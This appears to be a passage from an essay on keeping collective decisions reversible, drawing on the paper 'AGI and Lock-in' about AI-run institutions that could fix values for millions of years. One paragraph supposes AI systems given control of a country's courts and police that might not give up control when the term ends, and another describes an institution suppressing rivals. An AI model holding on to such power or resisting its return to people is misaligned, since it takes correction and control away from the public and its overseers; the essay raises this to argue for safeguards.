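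Suppose there is a 20% chance that a project will turn out to be a mistake and do 100 units of harm if it continues. If people could discover the mistake in time and cancel the project, limiting the harm to 10 units, the expected harm would be 0.2 × 10 = 2. If they could not cancel it, the expected harm would be 0.2 × 100 = 20. Keeping the decision reversible is therefore worth up to 18 units, even to people who are fairly confident that the project is a good idea.

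Advanced AI could make far more decisions irreversible. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. "Lock-in" is the point after which an important feature of the long-term future, such as the values of powerful actors, becomes much harder to change.

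Human institutions drift because people die, forget and disagree with their predecessors. An institution run by AI could store an exact record of its founders' values in many places and correct any copying errors. If its systems began to change their goals, it could reset them to an earlier state or settle questions by a majority vote among many copies. With enough military and economic power, it could also stop anyone from building a rival.

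Such an institution might even be able to question a body that no longer exists. If it had stored the founders' minds, it could restart them and ask what they thought about a new situation. It could reset the copies each time, so that nothing they learned would change their values. A convenor could do the same with simulated deliberators whom it would otherwise delete. This would be the opposite of what Jefferson wanted, because the founders could answer questions forever and nobody born later could permanently change their minds.

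*AGI and Lock-in* claims only that this is feasible, not likely. It assumes that engineers learn to give AI systems reliable goals, and that most of the world's powers either agree to create such an institution or lose control to it. It also points out that some stability might be needed to preserve liberal democracy. But a constitution that protected future voters' power to change their laws would be very different from one that fixed those laws.

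Lock-in could also happen without anyone intending it. An assembly might approve AI control of a country's courts and police for ten years, after which a new assembly would decide whether to continue. The expiry date would protect the public only if people could still run the courts and police themselves and the AI systems would give up control. If officials had lost the necessary skills, the second assembly could vote to end the arrangement and find that nobody could carry out its decision. To make the expiry date enforceable, a convenor would have to keep people trained and test a return to human control before the ten years ended.

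Delay can also have irreversible effects. A country that waits too long to defend itself may lose the power to decide anything, which is why Madison thought one generation could fairly borrow at the next one's expense. An assembly that faces a permanent choice should therefore compare what its successors would lose under each option, including waiting. If waiting leaves them more choices, the assembly can recommend a temporary measure and say what evidence should lead a later body to make it permanent.
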